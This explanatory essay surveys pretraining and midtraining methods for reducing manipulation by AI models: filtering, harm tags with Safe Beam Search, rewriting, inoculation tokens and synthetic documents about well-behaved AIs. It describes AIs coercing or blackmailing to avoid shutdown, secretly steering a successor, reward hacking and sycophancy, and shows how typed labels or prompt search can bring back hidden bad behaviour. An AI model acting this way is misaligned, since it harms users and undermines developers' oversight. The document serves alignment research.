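A language model rewrote passages scored 1 to 3, adding context and explaining the harm. A page selling postcards of a lynching, for example, might become a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains the history. The rewrites used twelve formats, including podcasts and classroom lectures, and totalled about 100 billion tokens. Text scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses and explains why. The categories of harm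 included harassment, fraud and deception. The researchers replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with names and occupations to vary the speakers, then turned the dialogues into articles of moral education.

They also labelled harmful text with a special token, or harm tag. Unlike Korbak and colleagues, they tagged only the harmful text and scattered the tag at random positions making up 5% of the passage. When the finished model writes, an algorithm called Safe Beam Search keeps several candidate continuations. At each step it discards the half most likely to be followed by the harm tag, then keeps the most probable of the rest. The algorithm therefore relies on the model having learned to predict when harmful text is coming.

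Maini and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models and measured how often each complied with harmful requests. They tested the models after safety training and then fine-tuning on school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training. Each row below adds one safety measure to the row above, except the second, which replaces the raw web text with its safest part.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
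|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten passages | 33.6% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Plus harm tags and Safe Beam Search | about 8% |

In the second row, keeping only the safest text made the model more compliant with harmful requests, which counts against filtering. Maini and colleagues attribute this to the model never having learned how to respond to such requests. For instance, a model trained without examples of refusing a fraudster has little to draw on when a fraudster asks for help. The safe-only corpus was also narrower, which may be part of the explanation.

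When tags appeared only in fine-tuning, after ordinary pretraining, harmful requests succeeded about 30% of the time, nearly four times as often as with tags in pretraining. On standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the models with all the safety measures did about as well as the model trained on raw text.

All of these numbers measure how models respond to harmful requests. A model that refuses to write a scam email may still flatter users unprompted. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of each addition, because the additions were made in a fixed order and each one put more synthetic text about good behaviour into the corpus. The moral education articles are arguably closer to adding good examples than to rewriting bad ones.

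In the invented corpus, rewriting can do better than either filtering or labelling. Suppose the developer rewrites each of the 16 coercive AI passages that the classifier catches, so that the same AI in the same scene asks openly or accepts a refusal. This leaves 4 of 50 AI passages coercive (8%), compared with 12% after filtering. The difference is larger in shutdown scenes, where 3 of 20 passages remain coercive (15%), compared with 39% after filtering. Rewriting keeps the shutdown scenes that a filter would remove and turns them into examples of what an AI should do there. Unlike labelling, it doesn't require a token when the model generates text.

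This depends on the rewriter preserving the scene. If it turns the story of the ship's computer into a lecture on why threats are wrong, no AI speaks in the new version, and this simple imitator has as few shutdown scenes to learn from as it would after filtering. The rewriting in *Safety Pretraining* often changes the format this way. Rewriting can also spoil good fiction, and a model learns little about how real blackmailers write from a novel in which every blackmailer explains why blackmail is wrong.

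### When to start

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested whether the timing matters, using the same data and model size. They trained each model on 600 billion tokens. One model got the rewritten text, refusals and tagged passages from the beginning. Two others got only safe text for the first 20% or 60% of training and the full mixture after that, and a fourth got only safe text throughout.

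The best starting point depended on how the model generated its answers. With ordinary sampling, the models that started at 20% or 60% were usually the safest before and after instruction tuning, and those that started at around 20% were the most robust to fine-tuning on mathematics. With Safe Beam Search, starting at the beginning was best at all three stages. The base model trained on safe text throughout was the least safe under ordinary sampling, which matches the earlier result.

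Sam and colleagues think that a model may need to learn language and facts before it can learn properly from safety text, whereas tags work better the longer the model has had to learn which text they mark. The explanation for tags fits their finding that a linear classifier, applied to the models' internal activations, separated harmful from harmless text most cleanly in the models that had read tagged text from the start. An earlier start also meant more synthetic text, so the models differed in more than timing, but safety did not rise steadily with the amount of synthetic text.

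The safe-only model averaged 36.1% on tests of ability, slightly below the 37.2% of the model with interventions from the start. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, it scored 6.0% against 12.7%. All of these scores are low because the models are small, but rewriting is supposed to prevent a gap this large in factual recall.

To reduce manipulation, a developer should decide early how the finished assistant will generate text. Tagging data from the start of pretraining helps only if the developer also uses the tag during generation.

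### Teaching a label in midtraining

Labelling a pretraining corpus means training a new model from scratch. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to teach the label after pretraining, in midtraining. They were addressing a different problem, that post-training data often mixes what a developer wants with what they don't. Transcripts of a company's best salespeople, for example, might contain both excellent product knowledge and a lot of pressure on customers.

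Their method builds on inoculation prompting. In its usual form, a developer fine-tunes a model on examples of bad behaviour, each preceded by an instruction that asks for it. The model tends to associate the behaviour with the instruction, and it misbehaves less when the instruction is removed. Anthropic has used the technique in training some Claude models.

O'Brien and colleagues replaced the instruction with a new token that had no previous meaning, which they called the quarantine token. They wrote 300 million tokens of synthetic documents describing AIs that behave badly in quarantine mode and normally outside it. In one document, an AI in quarantine mode plays down a user's jaw pain and heavy left arm, and a researcher's note explains that the AI would ordinarily send the user to emergency services. They trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on these documents and an equal amount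 of ordinary pretraining text. After chat training, they fine-tuned it on 18,447 conversations containing dangerous medical, financial and sporting advice, with the quarantine token in the system prompt. They put some versions of the advice in German, Shakespearean English or verse to test whether the model would keep a harmless trait while dropping the harmful one.

Without any intervention, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to 49% of new questions on the same subjects. The rate was 41% on a varied set of other tests, including tests of deception and power-seeking. After training on the quarantine documents, the rates were 21% and 17% when the prompt did not contain the token. The harmless styles still carried over, to varying degrees.

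Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on the same subjects and about equally well on the other tests, so the extra midtraining had no average benefit in this experiment. The results also depended heavily on the settings. The method did not work consistently on a 30-billion-parameter model, and on a 550-billion-parameter one it clearly helped only outside the original subjects. More documents did not always help. In a separate series of runs, misalignment on the same subjects fell to 26% at 300 million tokens but rose again to 38% at 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models are poor at learning negated or conditional statements. Given enough stories about AIs behaving badly in quarantine, a model may remember the bad behaviour better than the quarantine. If so, λ in the formula above could grow with the amount of labelled text.

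Ordinary words could also trigger the misalignment. When the researchers told the model it was in quarantine mode, without using the special token, misalignment on the same subjects rose from 21% to 51%, about where it had been without the method. "Sandbox" and "simulation" had smaller effects in the same direction. None of these words made any difference before the fine-tuning on bad advice, so the fine-tuning linked the behaviour to a range of related meanings.

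Part of the benefit may not depend on the label's meaning. Documents in which the quarantine token made an AI talk about baking also reduced misalignment, though less than documents about unsafe behaviour. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, had already shown that an arbitrary fixed prompt during training can stop a trait from appearing when the prompt is absent. This can also happen to traits the developer wants to keep, so an assistant that learned to be kind under a good token might be less kind without it.

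### Who controls the label

When no label is present, the model has to infer one. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write this out for a label f and a next token xₜ:

P(xₜ | context) = Σ P(xₜ | context, f) × P(f | context), summed over the possible labels.

The last factor is the probability the model assigns to the bad label, which whoever writes the context can shift. In the invented corpus, this probability is 35% for an AI passage. If a user pastes in an angry correspondence full of threats and the probability rises to 90%, the coercion rate rises from 40% to about 84%, although the user has not asked for a threat. With the good token in place, the formula no longer depends on this probability.

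A single label token at the start of a long conversation competes with thousands of tokens of other text, so Castillo and colleagues give the label its own channel. A separate part of the network reads a list of features describing the next stretch of text, and the part that generates text can read this channel but not change it. During pretraining they also spliced together stretches of different documents, so the preceding text was a poor predictor of what came next and the model had a reason to use the channel. Their three-billion-parameter model resisted attempts to override its steering, while the same attempts succeeded against prompting and similar methods on comparable open models.

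Their channel has 844 features instead of one good label and one bad label. This addresses another weakness of conditional training. The developer must decide what counts as bad before pretraining starts, so someone who labels for threats and later wants to reduce flattery has to train again. With a broad vocabulary, a developer can describe the new target in a sentence and have software translate it into the existing features, although the translation is rough so far. When nobody sets the features, the model predicts them from the text, so the writer of the context regains some influence over the mode.

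Forgetting the label is likely to be a more common problem than an attack on it. A company that builds a product on the model may write its own system prompt and leave the token out, or a developer may carry out all of post-training on conversations that lack it. A model trained with Korbak's labels then falls back to its unlabelled default, which in the invented corpus is coercion 40% of the time. Labelling only the bad text would be safer, because a missing token would then mean good text, and the bad token could be blocked during generation. The imitator would then coerce 12% of the time by default, provided that the tag always came at the start of a flagged passage. Scattering the tags weakens this protection. If each position has a 5% chance of carrying the tag, the first ten tokens of a flagged passage carry none about 60% of the time, and the model learns those openings as ordinary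 text. This is presumably one reason why Safe Beam Search checks the tag's probability at every step.

A user who can produce the bad label can also trigger the bad behaviour. This is a known weakness of inoculation prompting, where the label is plain English that anyone can type. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* explains that if every training example carries the same instruction, training doesn't show the model where the behaviour should stop, so prompts that merely resemble the instruction can trigger it. Conditional training should have less of this problem, because the model reads good and bad passages on the same subjects throughout pretraining.

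Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, tried to make the label impossible for users to type. They adapted a technique from *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, in which Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2026) add a new word to a model's vocabulary and train only that word, to control traits such as flattery. Africa and Holmes trained such a word to stand for a bad trait, fine-tuned the model on bad examples with the word as the system prompt, and deleted the word before release. No text a user types can produce the deleted token. On one model trained with reckless sports advice, typing the English label produced misaligned answers 32% of the time after the best ordinary form of inoculation prompting, and 0.1% after the new method.

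But the method failed on the two traits closest to manipulation. One was sycophancy, measured by how often a model agreed with a user's wrong answer to a mathematics problem. With no label in the prompt, one of the models did so 27.4% of the time after the new method, compared with 29.8% after no inoculation and 17.7% after ordinary inoculation. The other was harassment in replies to an online argument, where putting the English label in the prompt still brought back much of the behaviour. One possible explanation is that the models already had these habits before fine-tuning, and a label added during fine-tuning can only hide what a model learns from the labelled text. The label drew harassment even from some base models that had not been fine-tuned.

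Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides a behaviour rather than deleting it. When they gave an attacker the model's weights and an automated search for effective prompts, much of the bad behaviour came back in two of the three models. Labelling a corpus has the same limit if the model's weights are released, because anyone who downloads the model also gets the token that marks bad text and can use it to generate more.

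## Adding examples of honest help and documents about AI behaviour

Filtering, labelling and rewriting all require developers to find manipulative passages first. Developers can avoid this search by leaving the existing corpus unchanged and adding text in which AIs and people influence each other honestly. The aim is to add enough that the manipulative passages become a small minority.

There is a strong case for adding text. Developers choose what the added passages contain, so they don't need a classifier to detect guilt trips. The model still trains on scam emails, and it needs no control token when it generates text. Added text can also supply good examples of situations such as an AI's shutdown, where the existing examples are mostly bad and filtering them out would leave few. Because few web pages show an AI in such situations, a fairly small number of new stories can outnumber the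 existing ones.

*Positive Alignment* (2026) makes a similar case for AI training in general. It argues that developers should deliberately add good data as well as remove bad data, and that the good data should draw on the ethics of many cultures so that a model does not simply pick up the typical views of AI researchers in San Francisco.

### Outnumbering the coercive passages

In the invented corpus, 20 of the 50 passages about AIs are coercive. Suppose the developer adds 150 passages in which an AI wants something and asks openly, gives its reasons or accepts a refusal. There are then 20 coercive passages in 200, and a perfect imitator coerces 10% of the time instead of 40%, although the developer has removed nothing. In general, with c coercive passages among n, adding a honest ones gives

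coercion rate = c / (n + a).

Halving the rate therefore requires doubling the total number of passages about AIs. Going from 10% to 5% would take another 200 passages, and reaching 1% would take 1,950 additions in all, nearly twice the size of the original corpus. The same additions lower the rate more if the corpus is filtered first. The filter from the earlier example leaves 4 coercive passages and 28.5 others, so adding 150 passages lowers the rate to 4 in 182.5, or about 2%.

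The 10% is an average, and it hides a choice that the developer has to make about where to set the new passages.

| Where the developer sets the 150 honest passages | Coercion in shutdown scenes | Coercion in other AI scenes | All AI scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 75% | 17% | 40% |
| All outside shutdown scenes | 75% | 3% | 10% |
| 60 in shutdown scenes, 90 elsewhere | 19% | 4% | 10% |
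| All in shutdown scenes | 9% | 17% | 10% |

Adding thousands of friendly conversations about recipes would give a result like the second row, where the imitator is as dangerous as before in the scenes that matter most. To do better, the developer has to foresee the situations in which an assistant might have a motive to pressure someone.

Unlike real models, the imitator also treats AIs and people as entirely separate. People coerce in 10% of their passages, so if a model gives equal weight to both kinds of speaker (w = 0.5 in the earlier formula), the 150 additions lower its rate from 25% to 10%. Adding more examples of honest AIs can't bring it below 5%, because text about people contributes 5 percentage points. Lowering that contribution takes examples of people treating each other honestly, and the developer would need 950 of them just to bring the human rate from 10% to 5%.

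### Demonstrations and descriptions

The new text can demonstrate honest help or describe it. In a demonstration, the assistant speaks. For example, a customer asks to cancel a subscription, and the assistant cancels it and gives the date access will end. A description is writing about an AI, such as a news article reporting that a company's assistant cancels subscriptions at the first request. The refusal dialogues that Maini and colleagues added to their corpus were demonstrations.

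Demonstrations train the behaviour directly, because the model practises predicting the assistant's own words in roughly the format it will use later. However, it may learn little beyond the phrasing or the particular situation. Descriptions train the model to predict text such as news articles, which an assistant seldom has to write. For them to change the assistant's behaviour, the model has to apply a fact about AIs to the character it is playing, which researchers call out-of-context learning. If this works, descriptions have the advantage of giving reasons and covering many situations in a few sentences.

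Many documents both describe an AI's behaviour and demonstrate it, since a story about an AI usually includes some of its dialogue, so a clean test has to separate the two. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) trained a model on question-and-answer pairs that described the habits of invented chatbots, and checked by hand that no pair contained an example of those habits, so the model had nothing to imitate. Demonstrations seem to account for some of the benefit of midtraining documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues replaced the demonstrations of certain rules with descriptions, and the effect weakened.

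### The alignment pretraining experiment

Tice and colleagues ran the main test of adding text about AIs. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, and varied only the material about AI. One model got the ordinary text. A second got text with most mentions of AI filtered out using a word list. The other two got the ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the total. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The documents were written as research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, science fiction and plot summaries, and most describe AI behaviour more than they demonstrate it.

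To measure disposition, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 scenarios, each with a good and a bad option, on subjects such as deception, sycophancy and power-seeking. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can either make it follow its developers' goals or secretly make it pursue the AI's own. The bad option is always somewhat appealing because it would help an AI with almost any goal. Claude based 2,671 scenarios on articles and podcasts about AI safety and 1,503 on a textbook. The researchers generated synthetic documents only for the article scenarios, about 2,800 of each kind per scenario, so the textbook scenarios tested whether the effect carried over to questions that had no documents written for them.

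The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model chose the bad option. The last two columns show the models after identical supervised fine-tuning and preference training, with a system prompt that told them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Article scenarios, before post-training | Textbook scenarios, before post-training | Article scenarios, after post-training | Textbook scenarios, after post-training |
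|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

Adding good examples reduced bad choices far more than filtering did. Tice and colleagues note that their documents often show an AI considering the bad option before choosing the good one, whereas the filtered model had read almost nothing about AIs in such situations. The drop on the textbook scenarios, from 40% to 6%, suggests that the model learned more than the answers to particular questions. But a single language model wrote both sets of scenarios, on similar themes, so the textbook set does not test behaviour in very different situations. Guessing would produce 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% may partly reflect uncertainty about the questions, but uncertainty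 does not explain the 9% for the model trained with good examples.

The arithmetic of the invented corpus helps explain how 1% of the text can have such a large effect. An imitator would go from 45% to 9% if the developer added about seven times as much good behaviour in these situations as the corpus already contained. One percent of the text could plausibly supply that much for scenarios as unusual as designing one's own successor, but this is much less plausible for guilt trips, which people have been writing about for centuries.

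Documents about badly behaved AIs made the model slightly worse on the article scenarios at first, but after post-training it did better than the model trained on ordinary text, at 21% against 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that reading about bad behaviour early on may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. The finding doesn't fit well with the idea that a model simply becomes what it reads about.

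Ordinary post-training alone can also make a model rarely choose the bad option. OLMo 2, an open model of similar size whose training included none of these documents, chose it about 8% of the time on the article scenarios under the same system prompt.

### Late insertion, stories and other variations

Changing the whole pretraining corpus is expensive. Tice and colleagues put the cost of training one of their models at about $35,000, and frontier models cost far more. They therefore tried adding the good documents only in midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens at the end, half of them synthetic. Adding the documents late took about a tenth as many synthetic tokens as adding them throughout.

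Before post-training, the documents worked better the later they came. Models chose the bad option in 9% of the article scenarios with documents throughout training, 6% with documents in midtraining, and 1% with documents at the end. Post-training removed most of this advantage. With the helpful-honest-harmless prompt, the rate was 9% for the models with documents throughout and at the end, and 14% for the midtraining version. A developer could thus get most of the benefit by adding documents to an existing base model. Late documents about badly behaved AIs also had a strong effect, and the harm persisted after post-training. Those models still chose the bad option in 42% to 43% of the article scenarios, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

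The additions slightly reduced general ability. The average score on seven standard tests fell from 49% to 45% for the model given good documents throughout training, and to 47% for the models given them late. The first model's largest drops were about 11 points, on two tests of everyday reasoning and school science. Some of the decline may be due to chance, since the researchers could not afford to train each model several times.

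Before post-training, combining the good documents with filtering lowered the rate from 9% to 4%. After post-training, the gap was two percentage points. The gain from combining them was smaller than the earlier tally for the invented corpus had suggested. One reason may be that the word list also removed neutral and favourable mentions of AI.

Tice and colleagues tested two collections of stories, and both helped far less than the documents built around the test scenarios. For one, they rewrote public-domain fiction to include a kind and steadfast AI, so that Huckleberry Finn, for example, travels with one. For the other, they generated 28,872 stories about a virtuous being with a made-up name, and later told the model to play that being. Most of a story describes scenery and other characters, which leaves fewer tokens about what the AI does. The moral problems in the stories were also usually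 milder than those in the test. The second row of the table for the invented corpus shows the same problem, since passages set in calm scenes do not help in dangerous ones. The result is discouraging for proposals to write fiction with AI role models, though Tice and colleagues tested only small models and these two collections.

A personality questionnaire came closer to measuring manipulation than the scenarios did. It measures Machiavellianism, the tendency to manipulate others for one's own ends, along with narcissism and psychopathy. Before post-training, the model trained with good documents scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy than the model trained with ordinary text. Post-training removed most of the differences. The models hardly differed on broader traits such as extraversion and openness, which suggests that the documents had a fairly narrow effect.

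Training on documents about responsible AIs did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in general. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice. All four became broadly misaligned, and none did consistently better than the others. A model trained on millions of these documents could still recommend total censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

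Jose and Stastny (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking, or cheating on the tests that determine a model's reward, as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. The model then defended this view in interviews and debates. But once reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, it became more broadly misaligned than a model that had never read the documents. A system prompt with much the same message prevented the misalignment. Documents that tied reward hacking to particular ethical opinions did steer the model as intended. Jose and Stastny conclude that, at the scale they tested, documents can create a new association but struggle to override an old one. Many stories already connect AI with deceit, so documents against manipulation have an old association to override.

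Tice and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their test consists of single questions with two answers, so it shows which answer a model picks, not what it does over a long task. Their post-training left out reinforcement learning and reasoning training, which are now standard at the leading companies, and its safety data covered misuse and toxicity more than the dilemmas in the test. Their models are small and work only in English.

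OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the same documents on a larger model, about the size of o4-mini, with reasoning training afterwards and no safety training. On the original multiple-choice scenarios, the model that had read about good AIs behaved better than the one that had read about bad ones, as expected. On most tests in open conversation, the two behaved similarly, and both did as well as or better than a model given no such documents. One exception, relevant to manipulation, was a scenario where the model faced replacement and could blackmail someone to prevent it. There, the model that had read about good AIs behaved better. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make alignment more prominent to the model, which then learns good behaviour more efficiently from later training. If so, some of the benefit comes from the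 documents' subject and not from how the AIs in them behave.

### Documents against conversations

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) is the study that most directly compares documents with conversations. It is about kindness to animals, a value the researchers chose partly because ordinary safety training includes little about it, which makes the effect of new data easier to see.

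Researchers trained one copy of an eight-billion-parameter model on about 2,500 documents, such as institutional reports, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then asked both models 26 questions seeking advice on farming, wildlife, research and other subjects, and a language model graded whether the answers took animals' interests seriously. The model trained on documents scored 76.8%, and the one trained on questions and answers scored 40.4%. However, the first model trained on about 27 times as many relevant tokens (5.12 million against 0.19 million), because the documents were much longer and the second model learned only from the short answers.

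The lead also disappeared with ordinary, unrelated fine-tuning. The scores were 47.9% and 41.7% after 2,500 examples, and 52.2% and 51.7% after about 5,000, when the difference was no longer significant. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the effect of their documents may have lasted less well than in Tice and colleagues' work because their own training started from a model that had already been through post-training.

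Some smaller findings matter for anyone writing documents about manipulation. Documents claiming that AI assistants are compassionate worked noticeably better than documents that praised compassion without mentioning AI, which supports writing about the character the model will play. Training on documents about animals also increased compassion towards people, compared with a control model trained on documents about urban density. The score also depended on which model wrote the documents. It was 46.7% with documents from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, against 37.3% and 38.4% with documents that two other models wrote from the same templates.

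Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports better results from conversations. The researchers listed the traits they wanted Gemini 3 Flash to have. A stronger model turned the list into forum threads, emails and research papers about a Gemini with these traits, and into chats in which the assistant showed the traits without mentioning them. The researchers then tested the trained models in situations unlike the training data. In one, a simulated therapy client tried to get the model to confirm delusions. In another, an automated interviewer spent five turns trying to make it violate a trait, for example by getting it to change its mind whenever the user objected.

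The chats improved behaviour on all of the tests, slightly on some and a lot on others. The documents helped on most of them and often added to the effect of the chats. The documents were clearly better at teaching models to state values. A model trained on them was much more likely to list the right ones when asked to name three important values. But the early versions recited the traits without reliably showing them in conversation. An assistant could likewise explain why false urgency is wrong and still use it to sell insurance.

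Writing good examples was hard. The team spent weeks without a positive result from documents, and its early attempts often damaged the model's general abilities. It got better results by starting from a pretrained model instead of a post-trained one, planning each document around a specific action and the reason for it, and rewriting the drafts heavily. Some problems came from patterns that nobody would notice in a single example. In one dataset, the assistant asked for clarification whenever a request was vague. Each example was sensible, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?"

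For manipulation, the same effect could make an assistant overdo honest help, for example by reminding every customer that they are free to say no. Training on synthetic text may also reinforce the habits it was meant to reduce. The team found that more than a fifth of its synthetic chats opened by validating the user's feelings, and the trained model picked this up. Removing those chats cut the share of the model's replies with this habit from 26% to 20%, but did not change how often the model confirmed delusions. The team also told its writers to avoid stories in which a frustrated critic realizes that Gemini was right all along, and anything that read like corporate propaganda.

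### Teaching the reasons

Conversations often don't show why the assistant behaves as it does. Suppose an assistant accepts every customer's refusal in a set of transcripts. It might respect people's decisions, or it might only want to avoid complaints. Both motives fit the transcripts, but they lead to different behaviour with a lonely user who never complains and wants to log off. An assistant that only wants to avoid complaints might make that user feel guilty for leaving, because doing so wouldn't lead to a complaint.

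Model spec midtraining tries to establish the motive in advance by having the model read documents about its specification before it sees any transcripts. Li, Wichers and colleagues proposed the method in 2026 and, according to Baines and colleagues, found that the documents can shape how a model generalises from later alignment training. Google DeepMind adds that teaching the reasons behind a behaviour, as well as the behaviour itself, can also help the model generalise. Baines and colleagues got the same kind of effect in simple settings, although a few contrary fine-tuning examples were enough to undo it. Jose and Stastny point out that the experiments by Li and colleagues linked traits the model had not already connected, so the experiments do not show that the method can undo an existing link.

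Constitutional midtraining does something similar with a constitution like Claude's, and Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* describes a version of it. According to Baines and colleagues' summary, Cho, Tice and colleagues (2026) found benefits in several settings, but weaker ones when a model had to resist active pressure or a conflict after supervised fine-tuning. This is a serious limitation for manipulation, because assistants have the most reason to manipulate when they are under pressure. That pressure can come from an assistant's instructions, such as a monthly sales target, or from its situation, such as the prospect of being replaced. A model that is honest only without such pressure would pass many tests and still manipulate a customer who wants to cancel.

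### Writing about what AIs do not do

Documents stating that AI assistants don't manipulate people may be among the worst to add, even though they are the most obvious choice. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) use the term "negation neglect" for models' failure to learn negations in their training text, and Baines and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models can learn synthetic documents imperfectly when these contain negations. A model trained on many repetitions of "the assistant never threatens its users" may come to associate assistants with threats more strongly.

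The training objective suggests one way this could happen. One term of the loss for that sentence trains the model to predict "never", and others train it to predict "threatens" and "users" in a sentence about an assistant. A perfect learner would make those predictions depend on the "never" before them, but a real model may partly learn to associate the words with assistants.

A small addition to the invented corpus shows how much neglect a developer could afford. Let ν be the share of the added passages that have the effect of the sentence without its "not". If the developer writes all 150 additions as denials, the rate becomes

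coercion rate = (20 + 150ν) / 200.

With perfect reading (ν = 0), the rate is 10%, as before. If a tenth of the denials backfire, it is 17.5%, and at ν = 0.4 it is 40%, so the additions achieve nothing. In general, denials do harm when ν is greater than the model's starting rate. A model that coerces only 2% of the time would get worse if just one denial in thirty backfired, so denials are riskiest for the well-behaved models that most developers are trying to improve.

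However, mentioning the bad option isn't necessarily harmful. Tice and colleagues' documents often describe an AI that considers deceiving someone and decides against it, and they worked very well on the test scenarios. Unlike a bare denial, these documents also describe what the AI did instead.

*From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) provides some evidence for describing actions rather than constraints. The researchers trained models on descriptions of various values and tested whether the models' judgements of everyday conflicts shifted accordingly. The training clearly failed for conformity. About three quarters of the conformity descriptions used the language of constraint, far more than for most other values. When the researchers reworded them as actions, the results improved in all three models they tested, and the average effect went from negative to positive. Conformity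 is only one value, and restraint is part of what it means, but the same rewording would be easy to apply to manipulation. Instead of writing that an assistant does not use guilt to keep customers, a developer could write that it confirms the cancellation, gives the end date and wishes the customer well.

### Models that recognise invented documents

Synthetic documents about AI usually describe researchers, incidents and news stories that do not exist and that no other page in the corpus mentions. The LessWrong post *Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that capable models could notice this and realise that the people training them fabricated the documents. The post speculates that this could produce a paranoid model that deeply mistrusts its creators, and that the problem would be hard to see from the outside.

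One commenter on *Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that developers don't need to deceive the model. They can tell it that the stories are synthetic and meant to give it a good starting point for later training, and the commenter doubts that this would make the documents less effective. The commenter cites a finding that the reliability of a document's source made little or no difference to how well this kind of training worked, although that could change with more capable models. The commenter also argues that a model without such a starting point is more likely to resent its later training than a model with one is to resent the stories.

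Honesty in the documents seems especially important when they are meant to teach honest influence. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that appeals to trusted institutions were particularly effective at making their model more compassionate. Their template included one claim about compassionate AI attributed to recent research at Berkeley and another supposedly confirmed by an institution picked at random from a list. Inventing authority is a standard manipulation technique, and a corpus that relies on it gives the model thousands of examples of manipulation.

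## Leaving pretraining alone and correcting the model afterwards

A developer can also leave manipulative text in the corpus, without labels or counterexamples, and correct the model's manipulative habits in post-training. This is roughly current practice, and there are serious arguments for it. Training on manipulative text may make a model easier to correct, and very large models may not need cleaner data. Some manipulation also comes from post-training itself, which a cleaner corpus would not prevent.

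### Toxic text and easier correction

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that whether training on more abusive text makes a model more abusive depends on what happens after pretraining. They reason that a network has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so some concepts have overlapping directions in its internal activations. A concept that is rare in the corpus tends to overlap heavily with others, so pushing the model away from it damages those too. In a toy network with a four-dimensional internal state, this overlap dropped sharply for a rare kind of data as they added more of it.

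They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, a one-billion-parameter open model, each on the same roughly 20 billion tokens of C4, a cleaned web crawl with very little toxic text. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, varying its share of the data across versions from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained two models on each mixture.

To see how cleanly the models represented toxicity, researchers trained simple linear classifiers to tell toxic statements from harmless ones using the activations of each attention head, one of the many small units that pass information between tokens. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model whose pretraining data was 25% 4chan than in the model trained on clean data, but more of its heads were very accurate. These are the heads that matter for steering, which corrects a model by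 shifting the activations of selected heads while it writes.

The table gives average toxicity from 0 to 100, as scored by an automatic classifier, on prompts from the ToxiGen dataset.

| Correction | Clean corpus | Corpus with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
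| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained with 4chan data started out worse than the clean model but ended up better under every correction. On one set of prompts, weak steering made it less toxic than strong steering made the clean model, though on a second set the strongly steered clean model was less toxic. Weak steering also did far less damage to the 4chan model's ability to predict ordinary text than strong steering did to the clean model's. With steering, the benefit of adding 4chan data peaked at about 10% 4chan and shrank beyond that. Without steering, an automated attack that searches for prompts that produce harmful answers succeeded at least 80% of the time on both models. With strong steering, it succeeded 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model and 46% on the clean model.

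Tice and colleagues' results fit this account, because their model trained on text about badly behaved AIs did better than the baseline after post-training. But Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions more readily than their unfiltered model, which does not fit.

However, Li and colleagues chose the toxic share of their pretraining data deliberately, and they argue that developers should design pretraining and post-training together. A developer who leaves pretraining alone gets whatever share the web happens to contain, and for manipulation that share could already be higher than is useful. The explanation about overlapping directions concerns concepts that are rare in the corpus, as toxicity is in C4, but flattery and pressure are common in ordinary writing.

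The gain also depends on the correction working. Suppose that it works in a share q of conversations and that in the rest the model falls back to its uncorrected behaviour. With preference training, the expected scores are

27.5q + 49.5(1 − q) with 4chan, and 38.9q + 41.4(1 − q) without.

The 4chan model is less toxic overall only if q is above about 0.42. With supervised fine-tuning alone, the threshold is about 0.83, because the toxic data improved that correction so little. A developer who expects users to push the assistant into unfamiliar situations, or who releases weights that others will fine-tune, has less reason to expect a high q.

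### Very large models and unfiltered text

People usually filter a corpus to improve its quality. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) argue in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that this reason to filter disappears with enough computation. They took random samples of Common Crawl, the public web archive that most corpora start from, and made five filtered versions of the smallest sample. The strictest kept about 2% of the text. They trained models of many sizes on each version for as long as more training seemed to help.

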